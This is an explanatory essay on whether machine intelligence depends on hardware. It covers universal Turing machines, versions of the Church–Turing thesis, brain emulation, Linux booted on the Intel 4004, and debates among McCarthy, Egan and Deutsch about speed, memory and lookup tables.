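# Does intelligence depend on hardware, and can machines duplicate brains?

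## The two claims and the ideas behind them

People have argued since the 1940s about whether a computer could do everything a brain does. Two claims recur in that argument, called here the threshold claim and the duplication claim. The threshold claim is that once a computer can do a small set of basic operations, it can run any program. On this view, better hardware adds only speed and memory, and intelligence depends on finding the right program. The duplication claim is that engineers could in principle build a machine that does what a brain does, because a brain is a physical mechanism whose cells obey the laws of physics and chemistry.

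People often defend the two claims together, but either could be true without the other. A machine could be intelligent without resembling a brain. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people, or that take far more computing than a person can do. Chess programs of his day, for example, used huge amounts of calculation in place of a human player's understanding. Conversely, it might be possible to copy a brain, but only with special components or on a computer too large for anyone to build. The duplication claim would then be true, but in practice success would still depend on hardware. Together, the claims imply more than either does alone. If some program can reproduce a brain, and any computer above the threshold can run any program, then a very old computer with enough added memory could run that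 program, although perhaps extremely slowly.

The ideas date from the years around the first electronic computers. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated the firing of nerve cells as logic, since a cell either fires or does not. Turing (1950) then asked, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, whether a digital computer could answer typed questions so well that an interrogator would take it for a person.

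### What "intelligence" means

Intelligence here has McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Intelligence comes in kinds and degrees. McCarthy would not answer yes or no when asked whether a given machine is intelligent, because he thought that intelligence involves many mechanisms and that computers had only some of them.

The definition excludes strong arms and sharp eyes, which help an animal achieve its goals but are not computational. It sets no requirements for how a system reaches its decisions or whether it feels anything while doing so. It also doesn't mention time, although goals in the world usually have deadlines and an extremely slow machine will achieve few of them.

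McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent, so we still judge intelligence by comparison with people. The word "computational" is also a problem because it presupposes that brains achieve their goals by computing, which some opponents deny. When that is in dispute, the fair approach is to consider the ability itself, whatever produces it. Turing avoided the whole difficulty in 1950 by proposing a conversation test, the imitation game, instead of a definition. McCarthy considered the test one-sided because a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine might know too little about people to pass.

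### Turing machines and universal machines

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Turing modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. It has an endless tape divided into squares, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a state is a setting, like the position of a dial. At each step, the machine follows a rule that depends only on its current state and the scanned symbol. The rule fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

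The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has an example that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. On a blank tape only two of its rules ever apply:

| State | Scanned square | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | 1 | right | 1 |

The machine begins in state 1 over a blank square. It writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. The next square is also blank, so it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. The tape now reads 01, and two steps later it reads 0101, and so on. The state is the only memory the machine needs to determine which digit comes next. With longer lists of rules, a machine can add numbers, compare strings of letters or work out the digits of pi.

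This machine does one job, but Turing showed in 1936 that a different job does not require a different machine, because rules are strings of symbols and can be written on a tape like any other symbols. In his notation, a state is the letter D followed by some number of As, and a symbol is D followed by some number of Cs. The rule for state 2 in the table becomes DAADDCRDA, where R means "right". In the encyclopedia's version, a blank and a 0 are the same symbol.

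A universal machine starts with such a list of rules on one part of its tape. On the rest, it records the tape contents, head position and state of the machine those rules describe. To produce the next entry in this record, it takes the state and symbol from the latest entry and searches the list, letter by letter, for the rule that begins with the same pair. It marks what that rule requires, copies out a new entry with the change made, and repeats the process. These steps require only finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters, all of which an ordinary Turing machine can do. The list is what we now call a program, and changing it makes the same machine do a different job.

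The hardware threshold is the minimum a machine must be able to do to count as universal. It does not depend on what the machine is made of. Turing pointed out in 1950 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design with wheels and cards, was equivalent in principle to the electronic machines of his day. He concluded that the use of electricity in both computers and nerves is a superficial similarity.

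A universal machine takes many steps for each step of the machine it imitates, and its tape is unlimited, unlike any real memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Turing wrote that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer could do every computing process. The practical threshold, meaning enough speed and memory for intelligent behaviour in useful time, may lie far above the hardware threshold. The Manchester computer of 1950 could store about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing guessed that a good player of the imitation game would need about a billion, some 6,000 times as many. But McCarthy thought in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough.

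### Three versions of the Church–Turing thesis

Universality is a proved result about Turing machines. How far it extends beyond them depends on the Church–Turing thesis, a name used for several different statements. In the 1930s, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at the original thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by following definite rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such rules consist of a finite number of exact instructions, produce a result in a finite number of steps, and require no equipment except paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. Logicians widely accept the thesis, partly because several very different attempts to define computation picked out exactly the same functions. Turing thought no one could prove it, because every argument for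 it ultimately rests on intuition.

The extended Church–Turing thesis is that any reasonable computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A job that takes T steps on one machine takes at most about T<sup>k</sup> steps on the other, for some fixed number k. If k is 2, a thousand steps become a million, which is still manageable. With an exponential slowdown, the same thousand steps could become a number with about 300 digits. Quantum computers are the expected exception. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, describe Peter Shor's quantum method for finding the prime factors of a number as a potential counterexample, because it takes polynomial time and is much faster than the best method known for ordinary computers. They add that some computer scientists doubt whether a quantum computer is a physically reasonable machine.

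The physical Church–Turing thesis is that a computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each put forward a version in 1985. The thesis does not require a perfect simulation because, as Deutsch saw, a machine that works in separate steps cannot perfectly match a system whose quantities vary continuously. Whether the thesis is true remains open. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions but develops in a way no Turing machine could follow, although nobody knows whether nature allows such a start. Copeland and Shagrir found "not a shred of evidence" in the actual universe against an even stronger thesis, but still judged it premature to call that thesis true.

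Confusing the three theses affects the argument about brains. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that a computer can simulate the brain's operations, and that this follows trivially from Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the inference. Church and Turing were arguing about a human clerk who follows rules, and their arguments don't support a claim about physical systems in general. So if the copy is to be a computer program, the duplication claim needs the physical thesis to be true, at least for brains. If the copy is to be a device with artificial neurons, the claim needs none of the three theses. The threshold claim relies on the original thesis for the phrase "any program", and on the extended thesis for the claim that a worse design adds only a tolerable amount of time.

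### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells by electrical pulses. A typical neuron has branching fibres called dendrites, which collect incoming signals, and a single longer fibre, the axon, which carries signals away from the cell body. The cell's outer membrane has a small voltage across it, which incoming signals raise or lower. If the voltage passes a certain level, the neuron fires. The voltage shoots up and drops back within a few thousandths of a second, and this pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels along the axon. Spikes are roughly all-or-none, meaning that a stronger input may make the neuron fire more often but does not produce a bigger spike.

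A synapse is the junction where an axon passes its signal to another cell. In the most common kind, a tiny gap separates the two cells. The arriving spike triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and their strength changes with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn.

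The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual figures for a human brain: 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, most of them glial cells, which support the neurons and also affect their signals. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind the 86 billion figure and argued that the true number is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average of about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron and a total of 150 trillion. Multiplying 7,000 by 16 billion gives about 112 trillion, so it is safest to treat the total as an order of magnitude.

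Modellers often replace all this machinery with a point neuron, a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. The usual example is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which the sum also drains away between inputs. A point neuron has no dendrites to process incoming signals, and it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

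### Simulation and emulation

Whether a model that leaves out so much could still count as a copy of a brain depends on what "copy" means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole nervous systems, distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that most people use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but can work in any way internally. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a stated level of detail.

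Their example is a language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it is a simulation because it has learned statistical patterns in the text rather than the workings of the writer's brain. A diary contains far too little information to determine those workings. The model and an emulation of the writer's brain would differ in unfamiliar situations. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up something plausible, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

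Whether a program counts as an emulation under this definition depends on the stated level of detail. A program that reproduces every spike in a brain, using point neurons and a connectome (a map of all the neurons and their connections), may emulate the brain at the level of spikes while leaving out the molecules underneath. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several such scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the capacity for change and the handling of neuromodulators. They also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how good an emulation it is, because a model can have the right kind of parts and still predict the real brain's activity badly. Computer scientists use "simulate" more loosely. They say the universal machine simulates other machines, but it reproduces their rules and states step by step, so in these terms it is an emulator.

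The diary example also helps separate three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a machine can behave intelligently. On McCarthy's definition, that depends on whether it can achieve goals, and a language model might do that well even if it is a poor copy of the diarist. The second is whether a machine can behave intelligently by using the brain's own processes. Only an emulation would, and a slow or damaged one might achieve very little, just as a sick person might. The third is whether the machine would have experiences, such as pain or the look of red. Neither intelligent behaviour nor a faithful copy answers that by definition, and some philosophers hold that even a perfect working copy of a brain might feel nothing.

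## The view that hardware above a low threshold sets only speed and memory

The argument for the threshold claim fits in four lines:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal machine can compute anything that any other computer can compute.
2. Intelligence is a matter of computing.
3. So, given enough time and memory, a universal machine with the right program can be as intelligent as any other system.
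4. So two universal machines differ only in speed and memory, and any further difference in intelligence between them comes from their programs.

Line 1 is a theorem about Turing machines and the many other designs that mathematicians have proved equivalent to them. It covers every computer that anyone could build only if something like the physical Church–Turing thesis is also true. Line 2 is built into McCarthy's definition rather than proved, and the definition doesn't show that brains work by computing. Lines 3 and 4 follow if the first two are true.

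Anyone who applies the argument to people must also assume that a brain is a universal machine, or at least that a person with pencil and paper is one. The theorem covers only tasks in which a machine takes an input, runs with no time limit and then gives an answer.

### How little a universal machine needs

The hardware threshold is so low that mathematicians have found universal machines in very simple systems. One is Rule 110, a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update together at every tick. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if all three are 0, if all three are 1, or if only the left neighbour is 1, and otherwise it becomes 1. Stephen Wolfram suspected in the 1980s that the system was universal, and Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004. Certain patterns move along the row at different speeds and change one another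 when they collide, and Cook arranged the collisions to carry out the steps of a computation. The starting row holds both the program and the data, and it must also contain repeating patterns that extend endlessly in both directions.

A two-counter machine holds two whole numbers. It can add 1 to either, subtract 1 from either and check whether either is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that this is enough to simulate any Turing machine, because one counter can store several numbers as the exponents of different primes. The numbers 3 and 2, for example, become 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup>, which is 72. To change the stored 3 to a 4, the machine doubles 72 by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first counter and adding 2 to the second, until the first is zero and the second holds 144. A few stored numbers can record the whole tape of a Turing machine, although the counters soon reach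 sizes that no physical device could hold.

### Linux on a chip from 1971

In 2024, the programmer Dmitry Grinberg gave a more practical demonstration by booting Linux, an operating system from 1991, on an Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor. *Slowly booting full Linux on the intel 4004* (Grinberg, 2025) describes the chip, which has 2,300 transistors and handles four binary digits at a time. Intel designed it for a calculator. It can add and subtract but has no instructions for logical operations such as AND and OR.

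Linux can't run on such a chip directly, so Grinberg wrote a program that makes the 4004 imitate a more capable processor, the MIPS R3000, and Linux runs on the imitation. The 4004 fetches one MIPS instruction, determines what it does, updates its record of the imitated processor and fetches the next, much as Turing's universal machine follows its list of rules. The type of memory made for the 4004 provides only 440 bytes on this board, while Linux needs about 4.5 million. Grinberg supplied the rest with modern memory chips and a memory card, which the 4004 reaches through a few pins. Most of the memory is therefore newer than the 1971 processor, but the argument depends only on the processor.

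The usual figure for the boot time, 4.76 days, comes from a software model of the board running at 740 kHz, according to Grinberg. Tom's Hardware, in *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU*, reported it as the time the machine itself took. The finished board runs at 790 kHz, which would shorten the boot to about four and a half days. At that speed the 4004 executes roughly 90,000 of its own instructions a second and about 75 emulated MIPS instructions, each of which takes some 1,200 steps. One second on the emulated machine's clock lasts 3 hours and 54 minutes. Tom's Hardware reported that listing the files in a directory took 16 hours.

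Grinberg's figures also show that speed depends heavily on the program. The first full version would have taken 8.9 days to boot, and he nearly halved that on the same processor by rewriting his code and stripping unneeded parts out of Linux. When he added a second memory chip, the projected boot time rose from 6.63 to 7.19 days because Linux had more memory to keep track of. He also wrote two programs to draw the same mathematical figure, the Mandelbrot set. The one using decimal arithmetic takes about 30 days, and the one using only whole numbers takes under 9 hours.

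Waiting longer could not have solved one problem. The official specification requires a memory card to receive a certain start-up message at least every 50 milliseconds, but the 4004 could send one every 200 milliseconds at best. Every card that Grinberg tried worked despite the delay, but a card that enforced the limit would not have started, and the machine would not have booted.

### McCarthy, Egan and Deutsch

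Three well-known defenders of the threshold claim have drawn different conclusions from it, and McCarthy's is the boldest about actual computers. He believed the machines of the 1970s were fast enough, which would mean they had already passed the practical threshold as well as the hardware one. He argued that computers had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities matched the mental mechanisms programmers understood well enough to write down. Programs had some abilities that children develop only in their teens but lacked some that two-year-olds have, a pattern that slow hardware would not obviously produce.

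McCarthy thought that if a program needs far more calculation than a person to do a task equally well, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He was also skeptical of exotic hardware, observing that inventors of new kinds of thinking machine usually simulate them on an ordinary computer first and then come to doubt that the machines are worth building. He gave no estimate of how much computing the undiscovered mechanisms would need. His opinion depends on their needing little, which the theory of universal machines does not guarantee.

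Greg Egan, an Australian science-fiction writer and former programmer, compared minds to computers in the *Aurealis* interview (2009) with the philosopher Russell Blackford, who posted the passage for discussion on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan said that his Amiga 500 of 1988 could do anything his iMac of 2008 could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, "apart from responding to external events in real time". He suspected that something broadly similar holds for minds. Beings a billion years ahead of us might think faster and know more, but they would use the same basic set of general-purpose tools, so people with enough patience "and a very large notebook" could come to grips with whatever they had to say. Egan offered the step from computers to minds as an analogy and did not claim to have derived it.

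The physicist David Deutsch has the most developed version of this view. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any being can understand. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could not be a higher kind of mind. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he divided the argument into two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

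He argued for the hardware half in Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch*. People can simulate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic, so brains must have at least that much computational power. No model of computation is more powerful, so brains can't have any more. As hardware, the brain, the chess engine and the language model are therefore all the same, and only their programs differ. It is hard to dispute that a person with enough paper can compute anything a universal Turing machine can. The claim that brains can't compute more than that depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis.

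The software half comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses. In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch inferred that anything that thinks, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. If so, no AGI could be as far above people as people are above insects.

Some scientists think that certain ideas require special hardware. Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees believes extraterrestrials might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we couldn't grasp with any amount of extra brainpower. Deutsch replied that any special hardware, whether for mathematical insight or for love, could only be another computer. It would be a piece of brain that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest. An artificial device that worked out which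 signals to send could replace it, and a person born without it could have the device fitted. Here the threshold claim depends on the duplication claim, because Deutsch has to assume that the signals are all that matters about the missing tissue.

### Whether learners have a threshold of their own

The software half of Deutsch's view amounts to a second universality, of minds rather than machines. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall similarly asked whether learning machines have a universality threshold of their own. A learner above it could eventually learn whatever any other learner can, and a better one would only learn faster.

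A universal computer doesn't automatically provide such a learner. A program that learns by fitting a straight line to the measurements it receives will never learn that a planet's orbit is an ellipse, even with unlimited data and the fastest computer in the world. More generally, as McCarthy pointed out in 2007, a program can learn only the facts and behaviours that its formalism can represent. He thought nearly all learning systems at the time were very limited in this respect.

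Programmers can widen what a system can represent, and perhaps eventually remove every limit on it. But while Turing proved that one machine can compute whatever any other computing machine can, no one has proved the equivalent for learning. The closest thing in theory is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. We don't know whether any practical learner can match every other, or whether people are such learners, and the universality of the hardware doesn't help answer either question.

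### Finite memory

No real machine is strictly universal, because none has unlimited memory. A device that stores n bits has at most 2<sup>n</sup> states, so if it runs for long enough without new input, it must either stop or start repeating itself. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (Axio, 2025) makes a broader objection to Deutsch. Something that could explain anything would have to cope with unlimited complexity, which no finite system, including a person, can do. Axio regards intelligence as a continuum, with chess engines at one end, people much further along, and the universal explainer as an unreachable ideal. Specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, would remain valuable even after AGI arrived.

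Deutsch had already told Patel that by "any" program he didn't literally mean any. People die, which limits how many conversations they can have, and nobody could solve some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. He denies only that people face limits of some other kind. Axio's continuum does not contradict that if the differences along it are in speed, memory and knowledge.

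Finite memory is a bigger problem when the memory is inside the head. Harald Striepe, commenting on Blackford's post, argued that conscious understanding requires holding many relationships in mind at once, rather than working through a single stream of tasks. This matters a great deal for people, though not for a Turing machine, which reads only one square at a time. A student can check every line of a long proof, agree with each one and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Egan's notebook would store the lines, but for his argument to work it must also supply the understanding.

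### Having the right program

Being able to run any program is also different from having the right one. Another of Blackford's commenters, wsinda, objected that earthworms have neurons and sensors much as we do, so by Egan's reasoning they should in theory be able to understand us. As it stands, the comparison is unfair to Egan, who limited his claim to beings who have mastered abstract reasoning. An earthworm's neurons don't make a universal machine because their connections don't let it follow arbitrary rules, as a person with a pencil can.

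Deutsch told Patel that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, and guessed that the ape's smaller memory would be enough. On his view, an ape's brain is already over the hardware threshold, yet apes explain nothing. People's ability to explain things must therefore come from their software, not from universal hardware. So the claim about universal explainers rests almost entirely on Popper's account of knowledge rather than on Turing's theorem.

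Even that software may come in degrees. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle, without having seen another cat do it. This looks like a guess followed by a test. If cats have limited creativity, people's creativity might also be limited, though less so. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, and that the same program would lead the next cat to do the same thing. Cats can't tell stories, as quite ordinary people do around a campfire. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the ability to tell stories and form explanations is unlimited.

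Patel also raised differences between people, which he took as evidence of differences in hardware. By his figures, 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip, and the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch accepted that brain damage can limit a person, but said that hardware could not explain the low scores of a quarter of the population, who could learn these skills if their culture and aims were different. As for the twins, he suggested that parents might be responding without noticing to some trait that twins share. This reply is weak because he could not say what the trait was.

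The threshold claim does not depend on that point, though. Deutsch noted that genes can supply software as well as hardware, so a strong genetic influence would not show which one makes the difference. And if twins do inherit similar hardware, it may affect only their speed and memory. McCarthy discussed a hypothesis of this kind from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, that all normal people have the same mental mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be speed, short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories.

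If no one knows the right program, a universal machine could in principle find it by trying every program in turn. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs that are 100 binary digits long, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Useful programs are vastly longer, and somebody would still have to recognise the right one. Engineers have far better search methods, but these also use a lot of computing, so a faster machine may make it possible to find the program at all.

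Chess shows how hard it can be to separate the contributions of hardware and software. Deutsch wrote that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to promising moves. McCarthy attributed their success to sheer calculation, and thought that beating a world champion with known methods took a machine able to examine 200 million positions a second. Both accounts have some merit. One of Blackford's commenters mentioned two programs that run on the same hardware, Chessmaster and Rybka. Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, a gap at which the stronger side takes about ten of every eleven points. But a program that examined those 200 million positions at the speed of Grinberg's 4004 would lose every game because it would run out of time.

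### Running a mind without understanding it

Egan's claim faces a further difficulty, because a person with unlimited time and the right program could still write out an alien's answer to a question without understanding it. Suppose the aliens give us a complete description of one of their minds as a program. A person with a notebook the size of a galaxy could execute it by hand, one step at a time, for billions of years, just by following rules for writing symbols. Eventually the notebook would contain the alien's answer to some question, and perhaps everything that went through the alien's mind on the way to it.

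The 4004 is in the same position. The processor it imitates has logical operations and runs an operating system, while the real chip lacks those operations and can fit only a tiny piece of Linux in its own memory. What is true of the imitated machine need not be true of the one imitating it. Computational universality therefore does not imply universal explanation, because a universal machine, or a person playing its part, may run a program that explains something without being able to explain it. An ant might also carry out a computation by laying and following scent marks according to some enormous plan, but this would not show that the ant understood the computation.

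Egan expected the aliens to explain things to us, and us to learn them in the ordinary way, so he could fairly reply that he never proposed simulating an alien's mind by hand. Another commenter supported him by citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work implies that if aliens think at all, we can translate their thoughts. That leads to Egan's conclusion only if every idea also breaks down into pieces small enough for a human mind, and a human mind can put them back together.

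The history of science gives this some support, since physics students now learn theories that only a few people in the world once understood. But those theories came from human beings, and the question is about ideas that did not. The neuroscientist Athena Andreadis, also commenting on Blackford's post, thought Egan was formally correct. She thought minds might well be equal in their power to decipher things, but might still think in fundamentally different ways and reach different conclusions, depending on "the chassis and environment".

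### Adding memory and speed to people

Deutsch's answer is to enlarge a mind that is too small for an idea, rather than give it a notebook. Any technology that gives an AGI more speed or memory can do the same for people, and he calls the worry that AGIs will pull ahead on ever better hardware a fallacy. People have been improving their thinking with technology since they invented writing and tallying. Enlarging the mind would meet Striepe's objection, because the extra memory would be part of the person's own thinking.

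The reply is a good one about what is possible in principle, but Patel doubted that anyone could expand human speed and memory so easily or so far, and Deutsch's examples don't remove that doubt. Deutsch told Sana's interviewers that an AGI that works very fast is simply an AGI with a fast computer, and that "a human can have a fast computer". But a person at a fast computer still reads, decides and types at human speed, while a program running on the computer doesn't have to wait for anybody. To make the two equal, engineers would have to speed up the thinking inside the brain or move it onto other hardware. Deutsch allows that speed itself matters. He said that a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, although an astronomer who needs satellite data will have to wait for it like everyone else.

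His view of existing AI follows from the same division between hardware and software. He told Sana's interviewers that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He believes that nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program an AGI would be. In December 2025 he told Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, that the field was nowhere near AGI and that existing language models were not the way to reach it. More powerful chips would not change that judgement, since he thinks the programs are of the wrong kind.

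Deutsch has, however, said what would change his mind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* covered a conversation on 24 September 2025 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to him that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. Altman asked about a future model that solved it and could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He gives the explanation more weight than the solution because he thinks human thinking is mainly choosing what to care about. He set no condition on the model's speed or the kind of computer it ran on.

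## The view that time and memory limits make hardware decisive

Critics of the threshold claim reply that anyone who says machines differ in "only speed and memory" has already conceded that hardware matters. McCarthy defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in the world, and most of those goals have deadlines. A driver has a second or two to brake for a child in the road. A machine that works out the right action after the accident has not achieved the goal, however good its program is. Egan said that his old Amiga could do anything a newer computer could except respond to events in real time, but conversation, driving, hunting and most paid work require real-time responses.

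Some goals don't require speed. A very slow machine might be a good mathematician, because a proof is still valid if it takes a century to produce. But the machine would have to keep running until it finished, and someone would still have to want the answer.

### Thirty-two years for one second of thought

Suppose a program can reproduce human thought using 10<sup>15</sup> operations for each second of thinking. This is a commonly quoted figure for the brain, although other estimates are thousands of times higher or lower. A computer that does 10<sup>6</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Egan's Amiga, would need 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, for each second of thought, and about 9,500 years for a five-minute conversation.

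Grinberg's Intel 4004, at about 90,000 instructions a second, would need about 350 years for each second of thought. A program running under its emulated Linux, at 75 instructions a second, would need about 420,000 years. Both figures are underestimates, because a 4-bit processor needs many instructions to multiply two decimal numbers.

The program also needs storage for its data. If a brain has 150 trillion synapses and the strength of each can be recorded in one byte, the data takes up 150 terabytes. Egan's Amiga used floppy disks that held 880 kilobytes, so he would need about 170 million of them. At a minute per disk, loading them all once would take more than 300 years. If the average neuron fires about once a second, the program would need nearly every disk for each second of thought, and changing disks would take ten times as long as the arithmetic.

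A defender of the threshold claim can answer that this only shows that an Amiga is too slow for one program. McCarthy thought that programs needing vast amounts of calculation were usually bad programs, and a program that did the same work with a billionth of the operations would run on the Amiga in real time. Nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists. The calculation still holds for any program that needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and for those programs the hardware alone determines whether a reply takes a second or decades.

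### The cost of imitation

Dividing one speed by another assumes that both machines take the same number of steps. A universal machine usually takes more, and the number of extra steps depends on its design. The last column below shows how long each design would take to imitate 10<sup>15</sup> steps if it took 10<sup>15</sup> of its own steps per second.

| Imitating machine | Steps needed to imitate T steps | Time for T = 10<sup>15</sup> |
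|---|---|---|
| Efficient universal Turing machine | about T log T | about 50 seconds |
| One-tape machine imitating a machine with several tapes | about T<sup>2</sup> | about 32 million years |
| Two-counter machine | at least exponential in T | a number of years with hundreds of trillions of digits |

The first row comes from a method that Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns published in 1966. Their machine has a second tape and keeps the symbols it is using close to its heads. It rarely shifts distant blocks, so the average step takes little time. The logarithm of 10<sup>15</sup> to base 2 is about 50, which gives the 50 seconds, ignoring a fixed factor that depends on the machine being imitated.

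A single-tape machine that imitates a machine with several tapes has to store all their contents on its one tape and move its head back and forth to find the right places. After T imitated steps, the used part of the tape may be about T squares long. If the head crosses all of it for every imitated step, the imitation takes about T × T steps in total.

The two-counter machine fares worst because it stores a tape as a number and can change the number only by 1 at a time. Ten squares of 0s and 1s can represent any number up to 1,023. Minsky's method then uses that number as an exponent of 2, and 2<sup>1023</sup> has 308 digits. Counting that high would take far longer than the age of the universe. Such a machine passes the hardware threshold but could never do anything useful, so passing that threshold is very little evidence of passing the practical one.

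Ordinary computers differ from one another much less than this, because they can access any memory location directly. The 4004 takes roughly the same number of steps to simulate each instruction, however long the program runs.

If the extended Church–Turing thesis is true, no reasonable computer can be exponentially faster than another. If brains count as reasonable computers, an ordinary computer could then imitate one with at most a polynomial slowdown. That would considerably strengthen the threshold claim but not settle the matter, because the T<sup>2</sup> in the table is also a polynomial. If quantum computers are a real exception to the thesis, the type of hardware matters far more than the threshold claim allows. With the obvious method, an ordinary computer needs 2<sup>n</sup> numbers to describe the state of n quantum bits. For 300 quantum bits, that is more than the number of atoms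 in the observable universe.

### A table of every conversation

Memory can also take the place of computing. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would do well in Turing's imitation game by looking up its replies. Its makers write down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that opens with that remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. It can continue for as long as the listed conversations last. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the intelligence in its replies was that of the people who wrote the list.

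Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in the 1950s that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. If two people type 1,500 characters in five minutes, the list would need about 2<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, or 3.5 × 10<sup>451</sup>, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The makers could save space by storing only one good reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half the characters, that leaves 2<sup>750</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>226</sup>, which is still far too many to store. A sixth minute of conversation would make the full list about 10<sup>90</sup> times longer.

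The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, allowed for much longer conversations. He assumed that two people would exchange at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits, a generous limit, before one decided the other was conscious. Even the table for that limit is finite, so in theory a computer could use it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the table as a trade in which enough memory reduces computing to a minimum.

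This is awkward for the threshold claim, which says that a universal machine can be as intelligent as any other system "given enough time and memory". With enough memory, the right program could be Block's list. Anyone who accepts McCarthy's definition would then have to call the machine intelligent or explain why looking things up doesn't count. Only limited memory keeps this question from arising in practice. A program small enough to fit in a real computer can't store every answer, so it has to work most of them out.

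### Complexity and the philosophy of mind

Aaronson complains more broadly that philosophers have asked whether a machine can compute something at all and left efficiency to engineers. He agrees that the difference between 10 seconds and 20 is a matter for engineers. But computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem needs grow with its size, deals with much bigger differences. He compares, for example, reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book.

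Everyday talk about knowledge takes time into account. Most people can check fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but far fewer can say what the prime factors of 1,591 are, although the same fact answers both questions. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, a person who needs a year to work out each sentence does not know Spanish, even if every sentence is correct.

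He concludes that, because the lookup table is finite, nobody can show that a computer must fail Turing's test by appealing only to what computers can and can't compute. A sceptic would have to claim instead that any program that passes needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the conversation's length. If that were true, no computer that fits in the observable universe could imitate a person for long, and the duplication claim would fail for computer programs.

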